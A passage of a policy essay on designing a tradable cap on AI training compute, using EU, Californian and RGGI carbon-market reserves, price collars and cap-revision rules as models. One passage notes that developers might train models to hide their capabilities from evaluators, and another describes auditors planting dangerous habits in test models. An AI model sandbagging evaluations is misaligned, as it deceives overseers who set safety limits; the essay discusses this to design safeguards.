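In the weak year, 20 allowances stay unsold and developers use less compute than the cap permits. In the strong year, the hard ceiling turns the cap into a tax, because a developer that wants to train more can buy any number of allowances at €6 million each without outbidding anyone. The authority would sell 130 whether it had set the cap at 70 or at 120. It earns €780 million from those sales instead of the €720 million it would get from selling 100, so it has a financial reason to leave the ceiling unchanged.

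The authority might try to offset the 30 extra allowances by issuing 30 fewer the next year. If the price reaches the ceiling again, this will not reduce the total, because developers can buy the missing 30 at €6 million each. If the number they want at that price triples every year, the authority sells 130 allowances in the first year, 390 in the second and 1,170 in the third.

A hard ceiling is acceptable if the cap is mainly there to make developers pay for the harm they may cause, to raise money for auditors or to discourage wasteful training. Thirty extra units then do about as much harm as any other thirty, and developers have paid for them. A hard ceiling can also be useful in the first year or two, when the authority's forecasts are poor and a price of €20 million might lead a legislature to repeal the law.

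Selling extra allowances at the price ceiling defeats the purpose of the cap if the cap is itself the safety limit. The authority may have set the cap there because evaluators can't examine more training than that, or because rival countries agreed to it in a treaty. China would have little reason to respect a shared limit that American developers could exceed by paying their own government. California's law requires the state to spend the money from sales at the ceiling on cutting an equal number of tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions elsewhere. A compute authority would have few comparable cuts to buy, because its market would already cover the large training runs.

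A soft ceiling with a reserve of ten allowances is a compromise. Developers can never use more than 110 units, and the price in the strong year is €6.8 million instead of €7.2 million. If 110 is too many, the authority can take the reserve out of the cap, as California did, by offering 90 allowances and holding back ten. The ordinary price then rises to €4 million, and the price in the strong year is €7.2 million, the same as with no ceiling. This version is better for a safety limit because developers never use more than 100 units.

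RGGI's experience shows that such a reserve may give little relief. Its reserve for 2026 was 10% of the original cap, which RGGI's *2025 Annual Report* gives as 78.5 million allowances, and one auction used up the whole reserve. A compute authority could release a quarter of its reserve at each quarterly auction, so that some remained for the autumn. It would also need a legal rule against any further release that year. Otherwise developers might plan larger runs than their allowances covered and count on political pressure to get more released, much as RGGI's traders tried to guess what the states would do next.

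### Choosing the floor and the ceiling

To set the ceiling at the right level for a tax, an authority would need to know how much harm an extra unit of compute does, which nobody can estimate with any confidence. It could instead start from what training is worth to developers, but that varies enormously. A run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's needs 38 allowances and, in the earlier example, €53 million of chip time.

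| What the developer expects the model to earn | Most it would pay per allowance |
|---|---|
| €100 million | €1.2 million |
| €129 million | €2 million (the floor) |
| €281 million | €6 million (the ceiling) |
| €2 billion | €51 million |

These figures ignore other costs, such as salaries. Even so, the collar covers only models worth between about €130 million and €280 million to their developers. A ceiling of €6 million would have little effect on a developer that expected its model to be worth €2 billion.

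Forecasts of total demand have the same problem. With this collar, the price ends between the limits only if developers would use between 150 and 250 units when allowances cost nothing. If they used 50 last year, their demand would have to grow between threefold and fivefold. If any growth between twofold and sixfold is equally likely, the price has a 50% chance of ending between the limits, a 25% chance of ending at the floor and a 25% chance of ending at the ceiling. A per-run compute limit would make demand less responsive to price, as California's other climate policies do for emissions, because the largest runs would be illegal at any price. But developers can postpone a run or use their chips for inference more easily than a city can stop heating its homes, so they may respond to prices more than carbon emitters do, though nobody has measured this because there is no market.

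The right prices would also change every year. If g were 3 and a unit of effective compute kept its value, an allowance would triple in value each year, and a ceiling of €6 million today would have to rise to €162 million in three years to stay equivalent. If effective compute instead lost two-thirds of its value each year, the equivalent ceiling would still be €6 million. California's rule, which raises the ceiling by 5% a year above inflation, would put it at about €7 million, far too low in the first case and a little high in the second.

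Auction bids would give the authority better information than forecasts. When California and Québec sold allowances at $32.48 in August 2026, bids ranged from the floor of $27.94 to $65.31, according to CARB's *CA-QC Joint Auction Summary Results Report* (2026). An authority could use the bids in a compute auction to estimate how many allowances it would have sold at any price it was considering. With only five or six large bidders, however, each would know that a low bid might reduce next year's ceiling. The authority could also base releases from the reserve on recent prices, as the EU's second market partly does, and release allowances when the price doubles within six months. That would soften sudden jumps without anyone having to know what a frontier run is worth. But prices could rise steadily by 60% every six months, reaching two and a half times their starting level after a year,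 without triggering a release.

Any estimate of the right price may be wrong by a factor of ten, so an authority with a safety limit should choose its quantities first. If developers must never use more than 100 units, for example, it can offer 90 and hold back ten to sell only if the price reaches a set trigger. If the trigger is too low, developers get the last ten units sooner than the authority intended, and if it is too high, they may never get them. Under a hard ceiling, the authority sells as many allowances as developers want at a fixed price, so setting that price too low could let them use several times the cap.

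## Reserves that change supply automatically

California and RGGI change the supply of allowances when the price reaches a set level. Since 2019, the EU ETS's Market Stability Reserve (MSR) has raised or lowered the number of allowances auctioned according to how many unused ones are in circulation, regardless of price.

### The postponed auctions

The reserve followed a temporary fix for the surplus of allowances that built up after 2008. According to the S&D Group, the centre-left group in the European Parliament, lawmakers had expected an allowance to cost €30 when they adopted the rules, but the surplus had pushed the price down to about €4. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 176/2014* (2014), the EU auctioned 400 million fewer allowances in 2014, 300 million fewer in 2015 and 200 million fewer in 2016. It planned to auction 300 million of these in 2019 and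 the other 600 million in 2020.

This postponement, known as backloading, did not change the total supply. Companies knew the allowances would return within a few years, so they had little reason to pay much more for them in the meantime. In a 2014 impact assessment, the European Commission expected the surplus to rebound in 2019 and 2020 and to average more than 1.8 billion allowances over the whole phase.

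In 2015 the EU agreed on a permanent rule. According to the European Parliament, it decided to set up the reserve in 2018, start it in 2019 and put the 900 million postponed allowances into it instead of auctioning them on their planned dates.

### How the reserve works

Every spring the European Commission calculates how many allowances were in circulation at the end of the previous year. It starts with the 1.75 billion that companies carried over from 2012, adds the allowances and international credits that have entered the market since, and subtracts emissions. By the end of 2025, supply totalled about 20.6 billion and emissions about 19.6 billion. That left 1,023 million in circulation, according to the European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026).

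The count changes the auctions for twelve months, starting in September:

| Allowances in circulation | Change to the auctions |
|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | The EU withholds 24% of the count |
| 833 to 1,096 million | The EU withholds the excess over 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | None |
| Below 400 million | The EU adds 100 million from the reserve |

Suppose the count is 1,200 million. The EU withholds 24% of that, or 288 million allowances, at 24 million a month. If the supply would otherwise have matched emissions, 912 million remain in circulation after a year.

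If the count is 1,000 million, the EU withholds only the 167 million above the 833 million threshold. Withholding 24% would remove 240 million and lower the count to 760 million, below the threshold. At 1,096 million both methods give 263 million, so the amount withheld doesn't jump where one rule replaces the other.

The threshold of 833 million comes from the original version of the rule, which withheld 12% of the count, but only if that came to at least 100 million allowances. The European Commission explains that 12% of 833 million is 100 million. When the EU doubled both figures, the threshold stayed the same, but a count just above it now removed 200 million allowances, while one just below it led to no change. A 2023 reform added the middle range to eliminate that jump.

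The reserve reacts slowly. The count for 31 December 2025 affects auctions from September 2026 to August 2027, between eight and twenty months later.

Small errors in the count also matter, because the count is the difference between two very large totals. From 2012 to 2023, aviation used about 173 million more allowances than it added to the supply, but the official count still treats those allowances as in circulation. ICAP reports that the Commission has proposed subtracting them starting in 2028. If the Commission had subtracted them for 2025, the count would have been about 850 million, and the EU would be withholding about 17 million allowances this year instead of 190 million.

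### Cancellation and the 2026 changes

At first, every allowance in the reserve could eventually return to the market. Since 2023, the EU has cancelled any allowances above a limit. This limit was originally the previous year's auction volume and has been 400 million since 2024. By the end of 2024, the reserve had taken in 2.7 billion allowances on top of the 900 million postponed ones, and the EU had cancelled 3.2 billion of the total, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Decision of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Almost 270 million more entered the reserve in 2025, and the EU cancelled the same number.

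That proposal, from April 2026, would have stopped the cancelling of allowances altogether. The Commission argued that the old surplus had gone and that a larger stock would help the EU deal with shortages after the mid-2030s. There was also political pressure. Energy Connects' *EU Offers Carbon Market Concessions to Tame Energy Prices* reports that some politicians had called for the EU to severely weaken or suspend the market, and that some traders had expected a bigger concession.

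The European Parliament's environment committee preferred to keep cancellation and raise the limit to 650 million in March 2027 (MLex, *European Parliament environment committee backs expanded carbon market reserve*, 2026). On 20 October, negotiators settled on 700 million, effective as soon as the law is formally adopted (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool*, 2026). Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions (Votemap, *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*).

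The reserve held 400 million allowances at the start of 2026 and will take in about 247 million during the year. The EU would cancel all of that intake under the old limit, but will cancel none of it if the new limit applies in time.

A separate proposal from July 2026 would halve the intake to 12% starting in 2028 and make releases more gradual. The next table compares the two sets of rules, in millions of allowances.

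| In circulation | Present rules | Proposed for 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | Withhold 288 | Withhold 144 |
| 1,000 | Withhold 167 | Withhold 120 |
| 900 | Withhold 67 | Withhold 67 |
| 350 | Add 100 | Add 50 |
| 250 | Add 100 | Add 100 |

If the count starts at 1,200 million and supply otherwise matches emissions, it falls to 833 million in two years under the current rules and in three years under the proposal. The European Commission wants allowances to stay in the market longer as the cap tightens.

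Graichen, Gores and colleagues (2026) argue in *Out of balance*, a policy brief from Germany's Öko-Institut, that the lower intake and the end of cancellation would weaken the reserve. But in their projection, keeping the intake at 24% makes little difference, because the count mostly stays in the range where the EU withholds the whole excess anyway. The lower rate would matter if emissions fell faster than expected, as they did in earlier phases.

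They also point out that the thresholds would shrink too slowly. The proposal lowers them by 4% a year from 2029, but the cap falls faster. The upper threshold was about 44% of the annual cap in 2019. It would be about 90% by 2030 and around 170% by 2040, so companies could then hold more than a year and a half's supply of allowances before the EU withheld any.

### How cancellation changes total emissions

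Closing a coal power station early normally just frees allowances for others to use, as Britain's carbon tax did. Economists call this the waterbed effect. Grischa Perino showed in *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed* (2018) that cancelling allowances in the reserve weakens this effect and makes the long-run cap depend on what companies and governments do.

Suppose the closure leaves 100 allowances unused while the 24% rule applies. The EU withholds an extra 24 allowances in the first year, then 24% of the remaining 76, and so on. After five years it has withheld an extra 75, which it cancels if the reserve is over its limit. If the surplus shrinks sooner, the closure removes fewer allowances. The effect is stronger in the middle range that the EU added in 2023, because every extra allowance in circulation leads to one fewer at auction.

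*An endogenous emissions cap produces a green paradox* (Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl, 2021) found that the same rule can cause a climate policy to raise total emissions if governments announce the policy long before it takes effect. If a government promises to close its coal power stations in ten years, companies expect allowances to be cheaper then and save fewer of them now. If they emit 50 million tonnes more as a result, the count falls by 50 million. Over three years at 24% a year, the EU then withholds about 28 million fewer allowances, which it would otherwise have cancelled. Total emissions rise by about 28 million tonnes, because other companies will use the allowances the closed power stations no longer need.

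A government can avoid this by cancelling allowances itself when it closes a power station. Germany cancelled only 514,000 allowances after plant closures in 2023.

### The case for the reserve

The Commission defends the reserve by arguing that it makes the carbon market work better alongside other climate policies. When those policies succeed and demand for allowances falls, the EU withholds the surplus. If they fail, it can release more. Perino's result supports the first half of this argument, since countries that cut emissions early can now reduce total emissions. The second half is untested because the number of allowances in circulation has never been close to the level that triggers a release. It first fell below 1,096 million in 2025.

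An automatic rule also changes supply much faster than new legislation. If the reserve's present rules had applied to the surplus of 1,750 million allowances at the end of 2012, the EU would have withheld 420 million in the first year. With supply otherwise matching emissions, the surplus would have fallen to 833 million after three years of withholding, well before the actual reserve began operating.

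An allowance cost well below €10 when the EU agreed on the reserve in 2015, according to Budín (2026) in *EU ETS allowance surplus falls, but over 190 million to be withdrawn*. On 17 July 2026, allowances for delivery that December cost €79.11, S&P Global reported. The reserve very probably contributed to the increase, because it removed billions of allowances that companies could otherwise have used. But the EU also tightened the cap during those years, so the reserve doesn't account for the whole increase.

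Politicians soon intervene even when the rules are automatic. In eleven years the EU has created the reserve, doubled its intake, added cancellation, changed or agreed to change the cancellation limit twice, and started debating whether to halve the intake. Companies that save allowances have to guess both how the current rule works and what the next reform will do.

### Saving for one large run

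A reserve based on holdings would work less well for compute than for emissions, because developers may have good reasons to hold many allowances. A factory's emissions are fairly steady from year to year, while a developer may train modest models for two years and then a very large one. Until the large run starts, a count of holdings does not distinguish the allowances saved for it from a surplus nobody needs.

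Suppose an authority issues 1,000 allowances a year and copies the EU's rules, keeping the quantities in the same proportion to the cap as in 2019. If developers hold more than 400 allowances at the end of a year, the authority withholds the excess, or 24% of all the allowances they hold if that is more than about 526. If they hold fewer than 200, it adds 100 from the reserve. The changes apply to the whole of the next year. Developers use 750 allowances in an ordinary year and save the rest, but in the third year they want 1,500 for a new generation of models.

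| Year | Allowances sold | Allowances used | Held at the end of the year | Change for next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 750 | 250 | None |
| 2 | 1,000 | 750 | 500 | Withhold 100 |
| 3 | 900 | 1,400 | 0 | Add 100 |
| 4 | 1,100 | 750 | 350 | None |

The reserve was meant to smooth out shortages but has made one worse, because the authority sells the fewest allowances in the year developers need them most. Sales peak the year after, when developers have gone back to small runs.

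If the cap is there for safety, a smaller peak might be welcome. But the reserve reduces the number of allowances auctioned, which affects everyone who buys there, and leaves saved allowances untouched. If one developer holds all 500 saved allowances, it can still use them all for its large run, while a start-up with no savings has to compete for 900 new allowances instead of 1,000. The holding limits described earlier would instead restrict the developer doing the saving.

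A rich developer could use the reserve against its rivals. Suppose total holdings are 400, and the developer buys and stores 100 more allowances than it needs. Its rivals have 100 fewer allowances this year, and next year the authority withholds another 100 because holdings have reached 500. At €3.6 million per allowance, the developer has tied up €360 million, which costs it €18 million a year in interest at 5%. Its stock is probably worth more than it paid. The tactic becomes much more expensive if saved allowances lose value with age. At the high rate recommended earlier, the 100 allowances would redeem for only ten after a year.

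The authority could reduce false alarms by leaving allowances committed to a run already under way out of the surplus, since they aren't spare, just as the allowances aviation has used in the EU aren't. A developer might then announce runs it doesn't intend to finish, so the authority would need to check that chips were working on them. Allowances for runs that haven't started would be harder to classify, because almost any developer with spare allowances could describe a large model it hopes to train one day.

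### Growth, delay and cancellation

The EU's thresholds are fixed numbers of allowances in a market that shrinks by a few per cent a year. If a compute cap tripled every year, a fixed threshold of 400 allowances would fall from 40% of the cap to about 4% in two years, and the authority would treat ordinary holdings as a surplus. If the cap fell by two-thirds a year to offset better algorithms, the same threshold would be 360% of the cap after two years, and the reserve would hardly ever withhold allowances. The authority should therefore set its thresholds as percentages of the coming year's cap.

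Delay is a worse problem, because demand for compute that grows fourfold a year increases tenfold in twenty months. A compute authority could count holdings every month from its electronic register and use the count to adjust the next auction.

Even an immediate response might be too small to correct a bad forecast if it is based on last year's surplus and the market has grown quickly since. In the earlier example of a loose first cap, the market quadrupled in a year. Developers had 1,000 allowances left after the first year and wanted 8,000 in the second, for which the authority had promised 9,000. If they could carry over the 1,000, they would have 10,000 available. Withholding 24% of the surplus would remove 240, and withholding all of it would still leave them with 1,000 more than they wanted.

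Keeping withheld allowances for later, as the EU now wants to do on a larger scale, would also be dangerous, because they permit more effective compute the longer they are held, just as developers' banked allowances do. The authority should cancel them within the year or reduce their number at the same rate as it reduces banked allowances.

Cancellation would lead to Gerlagh's paradox. Suppose developers hold 500 allowances for large runs, and the authority announces a strict per-run ceiling that will apply in two years. Developers then have a reason to train their large models before the ceiling starts. If they use 200 of their saved allowances this year, holdings fall to 300 and the authority no longer withholds the 100 it would have cancelled. A rule meant to restrain training has sped it up and added 100 allowances to the long-run total. To prevent this, the authority could apply a new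 ceiling immediately to all runs that haven't begun.

### What should trigger a change in supply

The authority could instead respond to the allowance price or to measured capability, meaning how well the best models do on tests of skills such as hacking or automated AI research. The same event affects the three triggers differently.

| Event | Trigger based on holdings | Trigger based on price | Trigger based on capability |
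|---|---|---|---|
| Investors lose interest in AI | Supply falls after the count | Supply falls as soon as the price does | No change |
| Developers save for large runs | Supply falls | Supply may rise, because saving pushes up the price | No change until evaluators test the new models |
| A new algorithm makes training more profitable | Supply may rise, as developers use up their savings | Supply rises | Supply falls if models become too capable |

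The last row matters most for a safety cap. A price trigger would add compute when each FLOP had become more powerful, while a capability trigger would reduce it. A holdings trigger could do either, because developers might use their saved allowances at once or save more to train a better model later.

The reserve for the EU's second carbon market releases allowances based on both their price and the number in circulation. In October 2026 ministers approved doubling the release at the €45 price trigger to 40 million allowances, according to The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (2026). The reserve also releases allowances when fewer than 260 million are in circulation. The Council of the EU now wants the size of that release to depend on how far the number has fallen, so that a small change near the threshold has a small effect.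 Combining the two triggers makes sense for transport and heating fuels, where the main fear is a sudden shortage. A compute authority that used the same design would have two ways to loosen its cap, but neither would respond to what the models can do.

A low price is still a useful signal, because a price floor lets the authority withhold allowances at once without knowing why demand is weak. Releasing allowances automatically when the price is high is dangerous.

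Measured capability is closest to the harm a safety cap is meant to prevent, and the AI Futures Project's proposals already use it to adjust their limits. But capability is much harder to measure than a price or the number of banked allowances. A model's score depends on how much inference compute evaluators let it use, so the rule would have to set that amount in advance and raise it as inference gets cheaper. Tests also go out of date once every new model passes them.

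A developer that needs more allowances would want its model to score badly, and might train it to hide what it can do or keep its best model away from the evaluators. A developer that has just finished a very capable model might prefer a high score, because the resulting cut in supply would hurt rivals still trying to catch up. Evaluators would need to get access to unreleased models and compare official scores with what developers tell their customers.

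An authority could limit the damage from a bad test by using capability only to decide whether to release allowances it has already held back. Suppose 1,000 allowances a year is the most it considers safe. It could auction 800 and keep 200 in reserve, then release 50 each quarter while the best models stayed well below a published danger level. It would release fewer as they approached that level, much as the EU's middle range shrinks the response near a threshold, and cancel any it hadn't released by December. Even if evaluators wrongly judged a model to be safe, developers would get no more than 1,000 allowances from that year's supply. Wrongly judging a model to be dangerous would cost them at most a fifth of that supply.

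## Rules for revising the cap

A reserve adjusts supply around an existing cap. The cap also has to change, because at g = 3 the same number of FLOP trains a much more capable model each year. A legislature can fix the changes in advance, tie them to a measurement, or leave them to experts.

### Five years from a cap of 100

Suppose the authority issues 100 allowances in the first year. One unit of effective compute is again the amount one allowance permits in that year. The table shows three possible paths at g = 3. The EU-style cap falls by 4.3 allowances a year, matching the EU's present linear reduction factor of 4.3%. The cap in the last column falls just fast enough to hold effective compute at 100 units.

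| Year | Effective compute under a fixed cap | EU-style cap | Effective compute under the EU-style cap | Cap that holds effective compute at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 300 | 95.7 | 287 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 900 | 91.4 | 823 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 87.1 | 2,352 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 8,100 | 82.8 | 6,707 | 1.2 |

By year five the EU-style cap has removed 17% of the allowances, yet effective compute is 67 times its first-year level. Holding effective compute steady takes a 67% cut every year. Cutting the same number of allowances each year can't do this. If the authority cut 24.7 allowances a year, the cap would reach 1.2 in year five, as it would with the 67% cuts, but effective compute would climb to 700 units in year four before falling back to 100.

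An authority may be willing to let effective compute grow somewhat. The general rule is:

next year's cap = this year's cap × permitted growth in effective compute ÷ g

If effective compute is allowed to double every year, the cap falls by a third each year, from 100 allowances to 19.8 in year five. If it is allowed to triple, the cap stays at 100.

Efficiency also grows within each year. By December, an allowance covers almost three times as much effective compute as it did in January, so developers who spread 100 allowances evenly over the first year would get about 182 units of effective compute. The authority can offset most of this gain by issuing allowances monthly and making each batch just under 9% smaller than the last.

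Errors in g compound each year. If the authority assumes g is 3 and it is really 4, effective compute is (4 ÷ 3)⁴, or 3.2 times, too high by year five. If g is really 10, effective compute is 123 times too high. The authority could reasonably assume a g of 10 when reducing the value of saved allowances, because developers would lose only the benefit of saving. Assuming 10 when setting the cap would be far more harmful. If the true g were 3, developers would have less than one unit of effective compute in year five instead of 100.

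Measuring the total gain in efficiency since the base year is safer than multiplying one year's guess by the next. Suppose the authority assumes that efficiency triples each year, then learns just before year four that it has been quadrupling all along. Efficiency in year four will be 64 times its original level, so the authority issues 1.6 allowances for every 100 it issued in year one, instead of 3.7. This 86% cut from the year before is hard on developers, but it stops the error from growing.

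The rules that an authority could use differ in who takes the measurements, how developers could manipulate them and how quickly they work:

| Rule | Who measures | How developers could game it | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Nobody | Lobby to change the law | On set dates, with numbers chosen years earlier |
| Efficiency index | The authority, from reports on training runs | Hide their best methods | Monthly or quarterly |
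| Capability trigger | Outside evaluators | Make models score badly | After a model exists |
| Perplexity limit | Auditors with a shared set of text | Change the data or the way the model predicts text | During a training run |
| Expert discretion | Appointed officials | Lobby or mislead the officials | Within days in an emergency, otherwise months |

### Schedules set in law

A fixed schedule lets developers plan years ahead and gives them no measurement to manipulate. It works only as long as the legislature doesn't change it, and the EU has repeatedly changed the schedule for its emissions cap. That cap fell by 1.7% of the base amount a year until 2020 and by 2.2% from 2021, according to Dwyer. A 2023 reform raised the annual reduction to 4.3% for 2024–2027 and 4.4% from 2028. At that rate the cap would reach zero in 2039.

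In July 2026 the European Commission proposed slowing the reduction to 3.7% a year for 2031–2035 and 1.7% for 2036–2040. It argued that keeping the present rate would be unrealistic and would go further than EU climate law requires. That law sets a target of cutting the EU's net emissions to 90% below their 1990 level by 2040. Agence Europe reports that under the proposal, the installations in the EU ETS would be almost fully decarbonised around 2048 instead of 2039.

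Governments had disagreed about the schedule beforehand. Italy had called for suspending the whole market, and France and other countries wanted the cap to fall more slowly. Spain, the Netherlands and five others urged the Commission to "resist gutting" the system. The environmental group WWF estimates that the proposal would allow an extra 2 billion tonnes of emissions, while Michael Bloss, a Green member of the European Parliament, puts the figure at about 1.4 billion. The Commission would also add supply not reflected in the reduction factor, including up to 260 million international credits and 250 million tonnes of carbon dioxide removed from the air and stored permanently.

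On 7 December the Parliament's environment committee backed a somewhat steeper path by 54 votes to 31, with two abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back stricter carbon trading rules, split with Commission's vision for 2030* (2026). The yearly reduction would be 3.8% in 2031–2033, 3.7% in 2034–2035, 2.7% in 2036–2038 and 1.7% in 2039–2040. The committee would also limit international credits to 140 million. If both paths use the same base amount, the committee's would remove 30.3% of it between 2031 and 2040, and the Commission's 27%. If the 1.7% rate then continued, the committee's cap would reach zero about two years before the Commission's.

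The committee's majority depended on a deal between the centre-right European People's Party, the centre-left, the Greens and the Left, according to Eunews' *Primo via libera dal Parlamento alla revisione dell'ETS* (2026). That majority may not hold, as the headline of Euronews' *EU carbon market reform survives key vote but still faces centre-right rebellion* (2026) suggests. The full Parliament is due to vote later in December, before negotiations with governments.

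This argument concerns one or two per cent of a base amount per year, starting in 2031, whereas a compute cap that offset g = 3 would cut allowances by two-thirds in the first year. The EU's legislative process is also much too slow for compute. The 2023 reform took 22 months from proposal to law, and at g = 3 efficiency would grow 7.5-fold in that time. A compute law would therefore need a correction that works without new legislation.

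### An efficiency index

The simplest rule would cut the cap automatically as algorithms improve. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, argued against basing regulation on effective compute, which adjusts for algorithmic progress, mainly because it is hard to measure. The estimate depends on whether researchers measure performance by prediction error, test scores or usefulness in practice. They also have to decide whether to test a model before or after post-training, and they cannot measure a new method's efficiency until someone has trained a model with it. Heim recommended using plain FLOP thresholds and having a government agency review them regularly.

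Heim was writing about thresholds that trigger closer scrutiny, which can stay roughly right for a year or two, but a cap needs revising sooner. The authority would also have better data than researchers had in 2024, because developers would report their runs to it. It could keep a secret collection of text and record the least compute any model used to reach a given prediction error on it. If that figure fell from 10²⁶ FLOP in the base year to 2.5 × 10²⁵ a year later, pre-training efficiency would have risen fourfold. To measure gains from post-training, the authority would also need a set of capability tests. Heim suggested that a fixed basket of benchmarks might one day provide a standard measure of effective compute, much as GDP per capita does for income.

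Developers would have a strong reason to hide their progress. Suppose a developer that always receives 20% of the allowances finds methods that quadruple its efficiency in a year. If it reports them, the authority cuts the cap from 100 to 25, and the developer gets five allowances worth 20 units of effective compute. If it keeps them secret and the authority assumes that efficiency tripled (g = 3), the cap is 33.3, and the developer gets 6.7 allowances worth 26.7 units, a third more. Its rivals also prefer the higher cap, so none of them has much reason to report the secret. To detect hidden progress, auditors would have to read training code and compare reported runs with the models the developer uses.

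The authority also has to choose whose efficiency to base the index on. Suppose two developers hold half the allowances each, and one has become four times as efficient while the other has become twice as efficient. If the authority uses the average, three, it issues 33.3 allowances to keep total effective compute at 100 units. But if the more efficient developer buys all the allowances, it gets 133 units. Basing the index on the most efficient developer prevents this and is the better choice for a safety limit, although total effective compute falls to 75 units if the two don't trade.

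Heim also objects that publishing figures on effective compute would let rivals see how far a company's algorithms had advanced and might make them race harder. The authority could publish only the resulting cap, but with five or six developers, everyone would still infer from a sudden cut that somebody had made an important discovery.

### Limits based on what models can do

An authority could measure models' capabilities directly instead of estimating efficiency. Lifland and colleagues suggest tracking progress with a single measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They would include some private tests, which are harder to game, and give outside organisations access to companies' internal models.

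To turn a score into a cap, the authority must know how much compute a point represents. Suppose the law permits the best models to gain 10 points a year and they gain 15. If each doubling of effective compute adds five points, the authority should halve its target for effective compute. The number of points a doubling adds changes as methods change, so the authority would have to keep re-estimating it.

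Capability scores are also available only after a model has been trained. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that MIRI would ideally limit capabilities directly, but chose to limit FLOP because a dangerous model may already be impossible to contain by the time developers learn what it can do. A capability trigger is therefore a reasonable way to adjust next year's cap but a poor way to stop the first dangerous model.

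OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit that could work while a model is still in training. In September 2026, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In a later post, he proposed common limits on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone".

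Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, so the limit would be a minimum. The great advantage of this limit over a FLOP cap is that nobody has to estimate g. A developer with better algorithms or data reaches the limit with less compute and has to stop sooner. Pachocki also published a graph in which pre-training improved much faster over the past year or so than before, which suggests that any g written into a law would soon be out of date.

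Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a simple limit on perplexity, in which developers train no model with a lower perplexity for at least a few months. They support it but prefer other ways of slowing AI, partly because developers could game the measure. For example, a very capable model could give every token containing a Z a probability of zero and still write well, but a single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite.

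Auditors would easily notice that trick, but others are harder to judge. A company might change how it divides text into tokens, train the model to predict several tokens at once, or add data that worsens the model's perplexity. Auditors could read the training code and data, then train the model a little further to check for hidden abilities. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test text, which would answer Pachocki's worry about comparing companies. In the post, Pachocki doesn't say who would enforce the limits.

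Post-training is a more serious gap. Larsen and colleagues think existing pre-trained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through post-training alone. Those AI researchers could then build smarter systems despite the perplexity limit. An allowance market that counts all stages of training would cover this gap, so the perplexity limit could replace the per-run ceiling if used alongside such a market.

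They also warn of an overhang, meaning unused progress that could later arrive in a burst. A company that stole the new algorithms or broke the agreement could catch up with the old trend very quickly. Nearly every way of slowing AI has some version of this problem. They think an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the damage from the burst outweighs the benefit of the extra time, and that lifting the limit gradually would reduce the burst. An efficiency index has the same weakness. If a legislature abolished the index after four years and went back to 100 allowances, effective compute would jump from 100 to 8,100 units.

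### Leaving the decision to experts

Experts can consider evidence that no formula anticipates. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, lets the Director-General, who heads its technical body, change the FLOP thresholds immediately for 30 days if waiting would create a security risk. The change then lapses unless the Executive Council approves it. The council's only initial members are the United States and China, and each has a veto.

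When the members disagree, the thresholds stay where they are. At g = 3, the effective compute of models under a fixed threshold can triple every year, so a country that wanted looser limits could get them by continually refusing to agree. A treaty could reverse this by lowering the thresholds automatically unless every member agreed to stop the reductions.

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is meant to address the problem by holding g down. It bans some research on algorithms and limits training runs above 10²² FLOP to techniques on an approved list. Inspectors from both countries must approve each of these runs in writing. MIRI admits that this is a gamble, because the treaty works only if nobody can build superintelligence either with 10²⁴ FLOP and the algorithms that exist when it starts, or with 10²² FLOP and algorithms developed in secret. If the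 ban succeeded, a cap could stay fixed for years, but inspectors would have to monitor research as well as chips.

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a similar power over the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Article 51(3) requires it to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The amendment, a delegated act, takes effect unless the Parliament or the member governments object within three months. Either can extend that period to six months, during which efficiency would rise by 73% at g = 3. Heim points out that better hardware is a poor reason to change a FLOP threshold, because it only makes a run cheaper.

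This procedure is probably fast enough for a threshold, but with a cap, officials would have to make a decision worth billions every few months, advised largely by the companies they regulate. A cap that follows an index, which officials can override, therefore works better than one set entirely at their discretion.

### Raising the cap when safety improves

An index that holds effective compute constant assumes that a given capability stays equally dangerous. Heim argues that it may not, because society may get better at defending itself or experiments may show that models are less risky than people feared. On this view, a threshold should fall no faster than efficiency grows, and it might even rise.

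The most ambitious option that Lifland and colleagues describe is to cap the level of risk itself, as judged by outside assessors, for example by keeping existential risk below 1% a month, or about 11% a year. Companies could then advance whenever they had strong evidence of safety, and they would gain from agreeing to use safer but less efficient algorithms. Lifland and colleagues consider this the ideal system if a government runs it well, but warn that subjective risk estimates leave more room for incompetence or abuse.

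An allowance market could use the same idea more cautiously. Suppose the authority treats risk as proportional to effective compute, and new evidence halves its estimate of the risk per unit. It could then double its target from 100 units to 200. In the second year it would issue 66.7 allowances instead of 33.3, so the cap would still fall, but more slowly. To issue more than 100, the authority would need evidence that the risk per unit had fallen by more than two-thirds in one year.

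Evidence for raising the cap would have to be hard to fake, because every developer would profit from a higher one. Outside researchers could secretly train dangerous habits into test models and check how many of those habits a developer's safety methods found. The authority could require two independent teams to get the same result before raising the cap, and then raise it in small quarterly steps. One credible warning should be enough to lower the cap. If the warning proves false, the authority can issue the withheld allowances later.

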